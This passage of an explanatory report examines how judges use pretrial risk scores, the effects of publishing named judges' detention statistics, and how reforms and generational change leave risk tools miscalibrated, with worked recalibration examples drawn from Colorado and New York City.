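Appointed judges also feel pressure as reappointment approaches. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (2021) examines New York's Appellate Division, where justices were 1.6 percentage points less likely to vote for defendants in the year before a reappointment year and 1.8 points less likely in the reappointment year. Because the justices seldom sided with defendants to begin with, these drops amount to 11% and 13% fewer pro-defendant votes.

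### Visible crimes and invisible detentions

When a released person commits a violent crime, reporters can name the victim and the judge. But because of the selective labels problem, neither reporters nor researchers can tell which detentions were needless.

A judge who detains people to avoid bad publicity will jail many who would never have caused any. Suppose a judge releases 2,000 people over a term, and one in every 1,000 commits a crime that makes the front page. The chance of at least one such crime is about 86%. If the judge instead jails half of those people, chosen at random, the chance falls only to 63%, and about 999 of the 1,000 people jailed would not have committed such a crime. A risk score would help the judge choose only slightly better, because the tools predict rare violent crimes poorly.

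### When judges cite the score

The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023 for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. The judges cited risk scores when doing so helped them and otherwise discounted the scores. Esthappan attributes this to pressure from caseloads, the law and politics.

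Under caseload pressure, judges relied on the score most when they were least able to check it. One judge said that when he had time, he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed. But he found the score most useful when he had run into court without reading the file.

The law required judges both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions, so they could justify rejecting either a high or a low score. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia disregarded a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a defendant with a low score because the charge involved a high-capacity gun magazine, which the tool didn't take into account. Both decisions may have been sound, but if judges can always find a reason to discount a score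 they dislike, the scores do little to constrain them.

Political pressure was clearest in the two counties where judges stood for reelection. In one, judges talked about a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that might put them in it the next day. Another judge said he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges often announced at the start that a validated tool guided their decisions, but when a score was inconvenient, they said they were ruling "despite" it.

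Esthappan argues that judges used scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The interviews are stronger evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they did so to be punitive, because the judge in the case with the unhappy victim used the score to justify release. Albright inferred that judges in Kentucky used scores for the same kind of reputational cover. Interviews with 27 judges also cannot show how often scores affected who went to jail.

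The interviews suggest a danger in publishing scores alongside individual decisions. Judges faced no political consequences for jailing someone with a low score, so publishing each score would make leniency toward high-scoring defendants riskier for them without making it much riskier to jail low-scoring ones.

### Fourteen judges in New York City

Campaigners have also used publication to press judges toward release. Scrutinize's *Cost of Discretion* (2023), written with a research institute and a New York University law center, names 14 New York City judges as unusually likely to order pretrial detention. The researchers analyzed more than 48,000 cases arraigned between January 2020 and June 2022. *Study Shows NYC Judges Who Are More Likely To Incarcerate* (Poggio, 2023) reports that they controlled for 16 factors, including the defendant's age and criminal record, the charge's type and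 severity, and the place and date of arraignment.

They then estimated that the 14 judges had detained about 580 more people than an average judge would have in similar cases, adding 154 years of jail time and more than $77 million in costs. That is about 17 extra people per judge per year. The estimated cost is roughly $500,000 per year of detention, which is probably more than the city would save by detaining fewer people, since it would still have to pay for the jail's buildings and many of its guards.

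The researchers called for new limits on judges' discretion, for the removal of the harshest judges from criminal cases, and for court administrators to publish more data on judges' decisions. Lucian Chalfen, a spokesman for the court system, replied that the report used "simple numbers, without any case context." The researchers answered that the 16 factors provided that context.

Chalfen's objection is strong when applied to a single decision, but less so for a pattern across many decisions. Facts missing from the data, such as a threat described in court, should largely even out if judges receive similar cases. Chad Topaz, one of the researchers, argues in Inquest's *When the Judge Used to Wear Blue* that the city's rotating calendar assigns cases fairly randomly.

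A harder problem is that the study uses the average judge as its standard. A judge who detains more people than their colleagues is stricter, but that doesn't show that the 580 extra detentions were mistakes. A strict judge may also be better than others at identifying the riskiest people. And if the whole bench detains too many people, an average judge does too, but the comparison won't show it.

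Bruce Green, a legal ethics scholar, told Poggio that such figures could help voters, officials who reappoint judges, and administrators who assign them to courtrooms. He cautioned that some judges will always fall at either end of the range, and that a gap may be too small to raise doubts about a judge's use of discretion.

In May 2025, Scrutinize made it easier to look judges up by launching a public database of more than 1,200 New York judges, described in Gothamist's *Judging NY judges* (2025). The database's pretrial detention figures ended in June 2022, so they were almost three years old at launch and predated a 2023 change to the state's bail law. Several of its measures detect only harshness. For example, users can see which judges imposed sentences that higher courts found too long, but the article mentions no measure of releases that went badly. The database may counterbalance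 newspaper stories about released defendants, but both are one-sided, and together they still do not measure how accurate judges' decisions are.

Advocates have used judges' records to argue against keeping a judge in office. WNYC's *State court officials will decide whether NY judges 70 or older can* (2025) reported that in September 2025 a group sent officials a letter urging them to retire a Queens judge whose rulings higher courts had reversed unusually often. The annual review of judges over 70 is normally secretive, but the letter opened at least one case to public debate. The letter concerned evidence rulings and sentences, not bail.

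### The Texas report cards

The Texas trial described in the previous section was supposed to test publication directly, in Harris, Bexar, Travis and Dallas counties. Dobbie and Yang planned public cards showing how many people each judge detained, the average bail and the racial gaps in both. Judges in the treatment group would also get emails linking to their public cards and private feedback.

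The campaign group Texas Center for Justice and Equity, working with Harvard researchers, published weekly cards on named judges in its *Harris County Felony Pretrial Detention Report* series (2020), starting with the week of September 20, 2020. Each card shows, by race, what share of the people in jail awaiting trial before that judge were there because they could not afford bail. It also ranks the judge's racial gaps against those of other judges in the county.

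One judge's cards show how misleading that ranking could be. The later figures come from the Texas Center for Justice and Equity's *Harris County Felony Pretrial Detention Report* (2023), and the counts are rounded nightly averages.

| | September 20–26, 2020 | January 1–7, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants in jail | 111 | 130 |
| Of these, unable to afford bail | 93 | 106 |
| Non-Hispanic white defendants in jail | 80 | 42 |
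| Of these, unable to afford bail | 40 | 33 |
| Rank of the gap between the two shares | Worst 25% | Best 25% |

The judge moved from the worst quarter to the best, even though more Black defendants and fewer white ones were in jail because they couldn't afford bail. The gap closed mainly because the number of white defendants held for other reasons fell from about 40 to nine. A judge could also score better on this measure by denying bail to Black defendants who couldn't afford it, because they would stay in jail but no longer count as being there for lack of money.

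The cards included no risk scores, missed court dates or new arrests, so readers couldn't tell whether a judge was detaining the right people. The Texas Criminal Justice Coalition's *Harris County Felony Pretrial Detention Report* (2021), a separate series published under the group's former name, ranked judges by the number of people they had in jail. In one week in January 2021, the judge ranked fourth had 262 and the judge ranked 22nd had 164. This kind of ranking makes judges look worse if they have more cases or their cases take longer.

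The cards stopped in July 2023. The Texas Center for Justice and Equity's *Harris County Reform Work* explains that the county paused the release of the data that summer. It is unclear whether judges in the other three counties ever received cards. Dobbie and Yang have posted no results, and the trial's registration, last updated in April 2021, still lists it as ongoing. Their later trial was to include Dallas and Bexar counties again, but with private feedback only.

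Even if completed, the Texas trial could not have separated the effect of publication from that of private feedback, because judges in the treatment group were to get both the feedback and reminders about their public cards. If the other judges' cards were also public, the trial would mostly have tested the emails and feedback.

The pause also shows how much outside groups depend on officials for data. Topaz says his research in New York was possible only because the state's bail reform law requires detailed arraignment records to be published. A county without such a law can stop sharing its data when the results become uncomfortable, though that may not have been the reason in Harris County.

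### Should the public see judges' names?

The case for naming judges in published statistics is strongest where voters elect them. Those voters already choose between named candidates, often knowing almost nothing about their work. Withholding the statistics doesn't protect a judge from a news story about one bad release, and a full record could help by showing how many other people the judge released without trouble. One judge told Esthappan that ethics rules prevented her from answering public criticism. The court could answer some of it for her by publishing the figures.

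The main objection to naming judges is that it threatens their independence. A judge has to be able to make a lawful decision that most voters would dislike, and a defendant's freedom shouldn't depend on the date of an election. Supporters of naming can reply that statistics describe a pattern across hundreds of cases and leave the judge free in each one. The elections study weakens that reply because it found that career pressure did affect individual decisions. High-risk defendants before a judge facing reelection were more likely to be jailed just before the vote than after it.

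The same judge also told Esthappan that people unhappy with a decision could show up on her lawn. Gothamist's *Dozens of NY judges have repeatedly sent people to prison* describes how reform advocates in New York press judges to jail fewer people, while conservatives and the police criticize judges for releasing too many.

Naming judges is therefore hard to justify when the published figure is only a detention rate or only a misconduct rate. If a court publishes names, it should include a table like Ellis's that covers each judge's whole term, so that a release in the first year counts as much as one in the month before the election. An opponent could still run an ad about a single crime by someone the judge released.

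### Publishing by court or risk category

Courts can avoid some of these problems by publishing figures for groups of judges. Goh and colleagues reported how often judges in each New York City borough followed recommendations, without naming the judges. The public can use the report to ask why similar defendants fare differently in the Bronx and Staten Island, and individual judges have little reason to fear being blamed.

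But averages can hide a judge who needs attention. If nine judges each release 80% of low-risk defendants and a tenth releases 40%, the court's average is 76%, assuming equal caseloads, and nothing looks wrong. The court could publish the ten rates without names. The public would then see that one judge is far from the others and could ask the chief judge, who would know which judge it was, what is being done about it. The federal dashboards are similarly private, but the public doesn't see even an anonymous list of judges' rates.

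Breaking the figures down by risk category would make them more useful. If a court jails 30% of its lowest-risk defendants, and 95% of those it releases return to court without a new arrest, residents can fairly ask for an explanation from both the judges and the people who wrote the decision-making framework.

Grouping judges by background can also inform appointments. Topaz and a colleague analyzed nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments. Compared with judges with no background in law enforcement or legal services, former prosecutors and police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention, and the cash bail they set was about 32% higher. In 2026 the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, told the judicial screening committee to recruit more public defenders and legal services lawyers. The New York study measured harshness rather than accuracy, however, and in the mid-Atlantic city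 former prosecutors were no less accurate than other judges.

It is difficult to keep judges anonymous in small courts, where lawyers can usually guess which judge is which. In Dane County, where one commissioner heard most of the cases in the trial, figures for the whole court would largely reflect his decisions.

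## How reforms make a risk model overestimate risk

The score a judge follows or rejects may be out of date. Developers build a risk tool from records of people whom courts released in the past, so its percentages reflect the reminders, supervision and bail rules of that time. If a county later improves these and people miss fewer hearings, the tool will overestimate risk, producing what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions," until someone updates it.

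### How a prediction outlives its data

Suppose a county builds a risk tool while its court sends no hearing reminders. Of 1,000 released people with a certain score, 300 miss a hearing, so the tool reports a 30% risk for that score. The county then starts texting people before each hearing, and only 180 of the next 1,000 people with that score miss one. The tool still reports 30% because its formula uses facts such as old warrants and pending cases, which the reminders don't change.

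The tool estimates P(Y = 1 | X, old rules), but the judge needs P(Y = 1 | X, new rules), where Y is 1 if the person misses court and X is the recorded facts about them.

Old records can also make a model overestimate risk. Daniel, the invented New York defendant, lost three points for a warrant from three years earlier. If his court had started sending reminders since then, he would still lose points for an absence that a text message might have prevented.

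Reforms can also make scores too low. If a new law frees people whom judges used to jail, and those people are riskier than their records suggest, the tool could underestimate how many people with a given score will miss court.

### What text reminders do

Reminders are a good test of the idea because researchers can randomly choose who gets them. Emanuel and Ho (2022), in *Tripping through Hoops*, ran a trial with 31,372 people in a mid-sized metropolitan area in 2018 and 2019. Half got no reminder, which was the court's normal practice. The rest got texts 14 days, seven days and one day before their hearing. The texts gave the time and place, the penalty for not coming and ways to reschedule. Half of those who got texts could also text questions to court staff.

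Both versions worked about equally well. Together they cut missed court dates by 39%, from 21% to about 13%. Some of the drop probably came from people rescheduling, which didn't count as missing court. The court had always allowed rescheduling, but few people had done it.

A tool built on data from the group without reminders would therefore have overestimated risk by more than half for people who got reminders. But the trial covered only traffic, municipal and misdemeanor cases, and it left out people without a listed phone number and those recorded as homeless. Reminders might do less for people facing felony charges, who may have stronger reasons to stay away from court.

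### Colorado's projections and results

Koepke and Robinson's idea seems to fit the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, which the state's counties began using in 2012. According to Stanford Law School (2019), the tool's developers collected records on 2,000 people booked into jail in ten counties and built the tool from the 1,315 who were released and whose outcomes they could use. It uses 12 factors, including phone access, housing and pending cases, to sort people into four categories.

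In 2013 Colorado changed its bail law to reduce the use of money bail and promote pretrial services (Luna 2017), which can include supervision and help with getting to court. NACDL's *The Colorado Bail Book*, a manual for defense lawyers, reproduces figures from two counties that can be compared with the tool's projections. The table shows the share of people who missed court.

| Category | Tool's projection | Denver, 2013 | Denver, 2014 | Mesa County, 2014 |
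|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 5% | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| 2 | 15% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 23% | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| 4 (highest risk) | 49% | 20% | 23% | 15% |

The projections for category 1 were about right, but those for category 4 were at least twice the actual rates. A Denver judge who took the 49% projection literally would have expected about half of the people in category 4 to miss court, but more than three quarters attended.

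Comparisons for the Public Safety Assessment show smaller gaps. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) says that studies, including a statewide one in Kentucky, have generally confirmed the accuracy of pretrial tools. It adds that performance varies widely by tool and setting, and that researchers stress the need for local validation. The Public Safety Assessment gives scores rather than percentages, so a county may itself introduce an outdated estimate when it decides what risk each score represents.

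### Did the reform cause the gap?

The timing makes it hard to credit Colorado's 2013 law. Denver's rate in category 4 was already 20% in the year the law was signed, and it rose to 23% the next year. Boulder Weekly's *Analyzing the risk* also notes that the law encouraged counties to use pretrial services without requiring them to, and Luna points out that judges could still impose money bail on low-risk defendants. Denver may have improved its own services before the law passed, but that would be a separate reform.

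Reminders alone probably can't explain the gap either. If they cut missed court dates by 39% in category 4, the rate would fall from 49% to about 30%, still well above what either county recorded.

In both years, the share of people in Denver charged with a new offense was less than half the tool's projection in every category. Court reminders are unlikely to have caused this, since Emanuel and Ho found that missing court did not lead to more new cases or jail bookings. A better explanation might be that the groups differed. The Denver and Mesa figures cover only people under pretrial supervision, while the tool's original sample also included many unsupervised people. Supervision may have improved people's behavior, or the counties may have chosen more reliable people to supervise.

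Local populations also differ. The projections are averages for the ten counties in the original sample, which included Denver and Mesa, and Denver's rate may always have been below average. The tool placed 8% of the original sample in category 4, compared with 23% of the people Denver assessed in 2013, so the category may have contained a different mix of people in Denver.

The 49% is also unreliable because it rests on only about 105 people in category 4 of the original sample, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. The developers also calculated it from the same people they had used to choose the factors, which tends to exaggerate the differences between categories. Chance could explain some of the gap of more than 25 points, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

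Judges may also have detained the riskiest people in each category. Suppose category 4 contains 50 people with a 70% risk of missing court and 50 with a 28% risk, for an average of 49%. If judges once released all of them but now release only the lower-risk group, the recorded rate falls to 28%, although nobody's behavior has changed. This is another example of the selective labels problem. A reform that leads judges to release more people should raise the recorded rate, but the figures from Denver and Mesa don't include how many people in each category stayed in jail.

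Later data weaken the case that the tool simply overestimated risk. *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project* (Terranova and Ward, 2020) covers 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016 in seven counties, with nearly half the cases from Denver. In this sample, 30% of defendants missed court at least once, compared with 18% in the original sample. More of the later defendants were in the high-risk categories, but applying the tool's projections to the new mix gives an expected rate of only about 24%, so by this measure the tool underestimated risk.

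Whether the tool overestimated risk depends on what counts as missing court. The 30% figure includes every absence in the court record, and pretrial staff said some people were recorded as absent when they were late or in custody elsewhere. Only 20% of defendants had an absence that led to a serious response such as a warrant. By that narrower measure, the tool overestimated risk slightly.

A county that wanted to separate these explanations would need the following data.

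| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| The reform lowered risk | Monthly rates for people with the same score, before and after the reform, in this county and in one that changed nothing |
| The county's defendants were always different | The county's own results within the original sample |
| The figures count different people or events | Supervised and unsupervised people counted separately, with one definition of a missed date |
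| Judges detained the riskiest people | Release rates by score and year, and results for similar people assigned to more lenient judges |
| The original estimate was a fluke | The original tool's results on other cases from before the reform |

Randomly giving some people reminders or supervision would measure the effect of those services more directly. The Colorado figures show that a projection can be badly wrong for the people a county supervises, but without data from such an experiment, they don't show that the 2013 reform caused the error.

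### When a generation changes

A tool can also go out of date without any reform. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) studied 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They built models to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24 for people born from 1979 to 1988, then applied those models to people born in the mid-1990s.

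For the older group, predicted and actual arrest rates matched closely. For the younger group, a simple model overestimated the chance of arrest by 89%, so a predicted risk of 40% corresponded to an actual rate of about 21%. A more elaborate model with 35 factors still overestimated it by 56%. The researchers call this error cohort bias, where a cohort is a group of people born around the same time.

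The models overestimated risk for Black people, Latinos, and white people and others, so the error was not just another form of racial bias. Adding earlier arrests to the models reduced the error but didn't remove it. Leaving out drug arrests, in case police had changed how they enforced drug laws, made almost no difference. But earlier research on the same people had attributed the change in arrests about equally to behavior and policing, so fewer crimes by the younger group only partly explain its lower arrest rates.

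The effect of a legal reform is easier to study than differences between generations, because a reform has a date and a court can compare people with the same score before and after it. Generational differences build up gradually, and they can exist between two people in the same courtroom on the same day, such as a 45-year-old and a 22-year-old who have identical scores but grew up under different conditions. *Marked by Time* (Sampson, 2026), by one of the study's researchers, lists changes in violence, policing, lead exposure and technology among the reasons to distrust "timeless rules for predicting risk."

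The facts that predicted arrest also changed. Having a parent or other caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant predicted a lower risk of arrest in the older group but a higher risk in the younger group. Montana and colleagues ranked the younger group using models built on each group. On average, only 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter were the same in both rankings. Lowering everyone's predicted risk by the same amount would not fix this, because it would not change the ranking.

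This evidence applies only indirectly to bail decisions. The participants were a sample of the general population, not people awaiting trial, and the models predicted outcomes up to eight years ahead, while pretrial tools predict outcomes only until the case ends. Cohort bias can also make scores too low. Arrests in Chicago fell sharply from the 1990s, but many of those trends have since leveled off or reversed, and a tool built during the low years could underestimate the next generation's risk. Still, long gaps between updates are common. Montana and colleagues note that New York City used a pretrial tool developed in 2003 until 2020 without updating it.

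### Why AUC can miss the problem

A tool can greatly overestimate risk and still rank people well. Suppose a court releases 100 people with low scores and 100 with high scores, and a reform then halves the number in each group who miss court.

| | Low scores | High scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk printed on the form | 20% | 40% | |
| People who missed court before the reform | 20 | 40 | 0.62 |
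| People who missed court after the reform | 10 | 20 | 0.60 |

Every percentage on the form is now twice the true rate, but the AUC has fallen only slightly, and that drop is due entirely to a change in who missed court. Correcting the form to say 10% and 20% would leave the AUC at exactly 0.60, because the AUC measures only how well the form ranks people by risk.

The AUC of Montana and colleagues' 35-factor model fell only from 0.730 for the older group to 0.712 for the younger one, even though the model overestimated the younger group's risk by 56%. Someone who checked only the AUC would probably have approved the model for continued use.

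Terranova and Ward's validation of the Colorado tool confuses the two questions. They counted any AUC reliably above 0.50 as a success and concluded that the tool assigned "the correct risk" of missed court and new arrest. But the AUC for missed court in the 2015 and 2016 cases was just 0.54, little better than guessing, and no AUC could show that 49% was the correct figure for category 4. They didn't compare each category's projection with its results in those cases. For a later group of cases, they did plot predicted against actual rates, and the two diverged at high scores, where an error is most likely to put someone in jail.

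In Mesa County, 15% of people in category 4 had missed court, less than a third of the 49% that the tool projected. County officials had the figures for each category but wrongly concluded that the tool was accurate. A page in *The Colorado Bail Book* shows that people in higher categories did worse, and states that local data showed the tool was "predicting accurately." The data supported the tool's ranking of the categories, but not the rate it projected for category 4.

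Ranking people by risk is enough if a county can supervise only 50 people and wants to pick the riskiest. But a decision to detain someone depends on the level of risk, because even the riskiest person in a group may still be likely to return to court. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, similarly argue that errors in the level matter most for criminal justice policy.

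### How an outdated score distorts a judge's record

Birch County, one of the two invented counties in the second section, recommends detention when the risk is above 25%. Suppose its tool estimates that each of 100 people has a 49% risk of missing court, but their true risk has been 23% since a reform. For simplicity, assume missing court is the only outcome that matters.

Judge Grant follows the recommendation and jails all 100, of whom 77 would have attended every hearing. Judge Flores has noticed that most people like these now return to court, and releases a similar group of 100. Flores is right by the county's standard, because the 23% who would miss a hearing is below the cut-off. But Grant's alignment rate is 100% and Flores's is zero, and Grant can cite the form to defend the 77 needless detentions.

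An outdated score can also make a judge look too good. The tool predicted that 49 of the people Flores released would miss court, and only 23 did. A court that compared actual results with predictions would credit Flores with preventing 26 absences, though the reform prevented them. Angelova and colleagues' method largely avoids this error because it uses the scores only to rank people and estimates misconduct from actual outcomes. The method would still give misleading results if the reform had changed who was riskiest.

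Requiring written reasons helps less than one might expect. Flores's real reason is that the court's new reminders work, and a reviewer looking for facts about the individual might reject it because it applies to every defendant. Slobogin's proposal to make scores normally binding would force judges to follow outdated estimates unless courts also carried out the regular re-evaluation he calls for.

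Mesa County's guidelines gave judges a similar excuse for being harsh. From January 2015, they called for cash bail and supervision for people in category 4 on all but the least serious type of charge, for which judges could also release people on their own recognizance. Judges could depart from the guidelines in individual cases, but a judge who set cash bail for someone in category 4 was following court policy, even though, by the county's figures, 85% of supervised people in that category came to court.

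The county later changed its policy for another reason. In March 2021, Chief Judge Flynn withdrew a 2018 administrative order after the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado complained about racial bias in the state's risk tools (Flynn, 2021). Pretrial staff could still recommend bond terms, and judges could still consider any information they thought appropriate.

A judge who distrusts a score may still be wrong. Montana and colleagues point out that judges, too, may be slow to notice that conditions have changed. A judge who spent the 1990s watching people miss court may overestimate risk even more than an old tool does. Another may release high-scoring people without knowing about the new reminders.

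When people released against the tool's advice do well, a court can get some idea of why by comparing its judges. If this happens with only one judge, that judge may be good at picking whom to release, but if it happens with nearly every judge, the tool's percentages are probably too high. A court whose judges followed every recommendation to detain would not have this evidence.

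## Updating the model after a reform

A court that finds its tool overestimates or underestimates risk has to work out which part is wrong. The error may be in the percentages, the points they are based on, or the cut-offs that turn scores into recommendations. Fixing one of these can leave the others uncorrected.

### Four repairs

In revalidation, the court only checks the tool's predictions against outcomes in recent cases, testing both how it ranks people by risk and the percentages it predicts. If both are still accurate, the court can keep the tool as it is.

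If the tool still ranks people correctly but prints the wrong percentages, the court should recalibrate it by keeping the points and attaching a new percentage to each score. This would be enough in the previous section's example, where a reform halved the number of people who missed court at every score.

Refitting means estimating the points again from newer cases, and perhaps adding or dropping factors. A court needs to do this when a reform changes which facts predict trouble. Suppose a tool deducts points for having no car, and the county then starts offering free rides to court. People without cars may now attend as often as anyone else, but the tool will still rank them as riskier. Assigning new percentages to the scores won't change that ranking.

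Moving the cut-offs changes the recommendation attached to a score. Officials should consider moving them when the law changes, or when they weigh the harm of jail against the harm of misconduct differently. New cut-offs are a poor way to correct a wrong percentage. If a county knows that its 40% risk estimate is too high, it could raise its cut-off for detention from 30% to 45%, but judges would still see 40% on the form, and some would act on it.

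### A recalibration, step by step

Suppose people with a certain score used to miss court 20% of the time, and after a reform only 12% of them do. The county has plenty of finished cases at that score but few at a higher one, where the form prints 40%. Statisticians usually update the percentages by shifting the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for a risk p, by the same amount at every score, because no shift on that scale can produce an impossible percentage. Subtracting eight points from every percentage would turn 40% into 32%, but 5% into −3%.

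| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds before the reform | ln(0.20 ÷ 0.80) | −1.386 |
| Log-odds after the reform | ln(0.12 ÷ 0.88) | −1.992 |
| Shift | −1.992 + 1.386 | −0.606 |
| Old log-odds at the higher score | ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) | −0.405 |
| New log-odds at the higher score | −0.405 − 0.606 | −1.011 |
| New risk at the higher score | 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.011) | 27% |

If the county recommends detention above 30%, the update changes the recommendation from detention to release. A judge who released someone last year against the advice would follow it by releasing an identical person this year. The judge's alignment rate will rise without any change in the judge's decisions, so a court should not compare rates from before and after an update as if they measured the same thing.

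Recalibrating the model changes recommendations only where the county writes its cut-offs as percentages. If the framework instead recommends detention for everyone with, say, 14 points or more, recalibration changes the risk estimate the judge sees but not the recommendation.

The correction also needs many cases. If the 12% comes from 200 people, the 95% interval for the shift puts the new risk at the higher score anywhere from 19% to 36%, which is too wide a range to tell which side of the cut-off it is on. With 2,000 people, the range narrows to between 24% and 29%. Even then, the calculation assumes that the reform shifted the log-odds equally at every score, which New York City's figures show can be far from true.

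### New York City's new percentages

The city's Criminal Justice Agency began using its current tool in Manhattan on November 12, 2019, and extended it to the last borough on December 2, according to *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020). Two research groups, Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, built the tool using arrests from 2009 to 2013. In *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), they report an AUC of 0.677 when they tested it on 2014 cases. They also used those cases to estimate how often people at each score attended every hearing.

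The state's bail reform took effect on January 1, 2020, and ended money bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. As a result, within weeks of getting the new form, judges were reading percentages that came from the old bail system. The reform also limited courts to tools that were "empirically validated and regularly revalidated," but it didn't define "regularly."

In its *Release Assessment Validation Plan*, the agency committed to replacing the percentages once it had enough recent data. The pandemic then halted assessments on March 17, 2020. In May 2025, Kitzmiller and Gewirtz published their revalidation, which used cases from 2022 and 2023. The agency announced the new percentages in *Updating the Data* (2026) on March 2, 2026, more than six years after the reform.

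The table shows the share of people who attended every hearing. The middle column comes from Peterson's early check of the tool, when about 60% of the cases were unfinished.

| Points | 2014 cases | November 2019 to March 2020 | Form since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| 23–24 | 89% | 95% | 93% |
| 21–22 | 87% | 94% | 89% |
| 19–20 | 82% | 90% | 83% |
| 16–18 | 76% | 84% | 72% |
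| 12–15 | 71% | 76% | 62% |
| 9–11 | 63% | 62% | 48% |
| 7–8 | 57% | 53% | 42% |
| 4–6 | 50% | 45% | 33% |
| 0–3 | 42% | 36% | 30% |

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's 2026 guide uses the same points and cut-offs as in 2020, so the agency recalibrated the tool and changed nothing else. The new percentages match those that Goh and colleagues quote from the revalidation, which suggests they come from the same 2022 and 2023 cases.

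The old form overestimated the risk of the safest people and underestimated the risk of people with low scores. It gave people with 25 points a 7% chance of missing court, when the newer figure is 4%, and people with 4 to 6 points a 50% chance, when the newer figure is 67%. It was about right only around 19 or 20 points, where Daniel scored.

These errors cancel out almost exactly. With the 2014 mix of scores, the overall rate of attending every hearing is 84.7% under the old percentages and 84.6% under the new ones. An official who compared only the overall rates would have concluded that the form was still accurate. An official who calculated a single log-odds shift from the people with 25 points, by far the largest group, and applied it to every score would have made the estimates for low scores less accurate. Judges would have read on the form that 56% of people with 0 to 3 points attend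 every hearing, when the newer figure is 30%.

For people with low scores, the outdated form's predictions were too optimistic, so New York is not a clean example of a zombie prediction. It is hard to tell how much of the change the reform caused, partly because the 2014 percentages include estimates for people whom judges had jailed. Under the reform, police also had to issue appearance tickets for many charges instead of holding people, and the agency doesn't assess people who get tickets. Someone with 10 points in 2023 may therefore differ from someone with 10 points in 2014 in ways the score doesn't measure.

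The same points still ranked people well, and the AUC rose to 0.796, as one would expect when attendance rates at the top and bottom of the scale move further apart. A refit could still help. Goh and colleagues suggest adding the charge to the formula because in 2022, after controlling for other factors, people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to attend court, and people facing burglary, robbery or petit larceny charges were less likely.

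The new figures also change how some past departures from the recommendation look. From 2020 to early 2026, a judge who refused to release someone with 13 points on a misdemeanor charge was rejecting the recommendation, and the form listed that person's chance of attending court as 71%. The better estimate was about 62%, so the judge had more reason for caution than the form suggested. A judge who set bail for someone with 25 points had even less reason for caution than the form suggested.

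### Cut-offs that stayed where they were

Keeping the cut-offs was also a decision, because Luminosity and the Crime Lab had set them partly by using the old percentages. They chose each cut-off so that releasing everyone at or above it would lead to about as many people missing court as judges' own decisions had in 2014. In their sample of misdemeanor cases, 5,648 people had missed court. They projected 5,836 with a cut-off of 12 points and judged that close enough.

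They first considered one cut-off for all charges. It would have kept the total the same, but the projected number of people missing court would have risen by 22% for nonviolent felonies and 41% for violent ones, and fallen slightly for misdemeanors. They chose separate cut-offs to avoid this, so someone charged with a violent felony needs 19 points.

That exercise can be redone with the new percentages, using the 2014 mix of scores and, for simplicity, ignoring the charge. Releasing everyone with 12 or more points would now lead to about 7% fewer people missing court than the old percentages implied, because so many people have high scores and those people have become more likely to appear. The designers' rule would leave room to release people with 11 points as well.

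The invented Ash and Birch counties would reach the opposite conclusion, because they set cut-offs by asking how risky a person must be before detention does less harm than release. The chance of missing court for people with 12 to 15 points has risen from 29% to 38%, so a county using that rule might tighten its cut-off. The same data can therefore support loosening or tightening, depending on the rule. Statisticians can't choose between the rules, and the city's officials should say publicly which one they are following, even if they leave the cut-offs alone.

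### Why good new data take years

Recalibration needs finished cases. Peterson warned that his early figures would fall as suspended cases resumed, and the later figures are lower at every score. If the agency had printed the early figures, judges would have read that 76% of people with 12 to 15 points attend every hearing, 14 percentage points above the current figure. Luminosity and the Crime Lab left out their 2015 cases because they could follow them for only six months after the end of the year, compared with 18 months for earlier cases.

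Updating the model with only the cases that finish first introduces a different error. A missed hearing tends to prolong a case, so these early cases include too few missed hearings.

The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) began with 134,253 assessed bookings from the last three months of 2019 and all of 2020. Only 23,353, or 17%, were usable, because the rest involved people who stayed in jail, cases that hadn't finished, or records that the council couldn't match. The council needed data from each county's jail, probation department and court, which most counties keep in separate systems.

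The pandemic made those months unusual as well. In April 2020 the state set bail at $0 for most misdemeanors and lower-level felonies, and many people were released without an assessment. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2023) for Sonoma County, which covers July 2020 to the start of 2022, acknowledges that the people in its data very likely differed from those the county would have assessed without the pandemic. A county that recalibrated its model on these data might have to recalibrate it again a year later.

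New York's revalidation avoided the worst of the pandemic, but the law kept changing. The Vera Institute of Justice's *New York State Jail Population Brief, 2019 to 2022* lists amendments to the reform in April 2020, April 2022 and May 2023, each giving judges more scope to set bail. Two of the three fall within the years that Kitzmiller and Gewirtz used, so their figures average over three versions of the rules.

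Small counties may never have enough cases of their own. California's council requires more than 200 usable cases before it will publish a basic validation. That may be enough for a rough AUC, but if 20 of the 200 people are in the riskiest category and eight of them miss court, the resulting 40% rate has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. Mono County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment compliance with SB 36 and AB 3364* relies on data from Modoc County, and Sutter County's *Pretrial Risk Assessment compliance with SB 36 & AB 3364* relies on data from Calaveras and Tuolumne counties, both on the grounds that the counties are similar.

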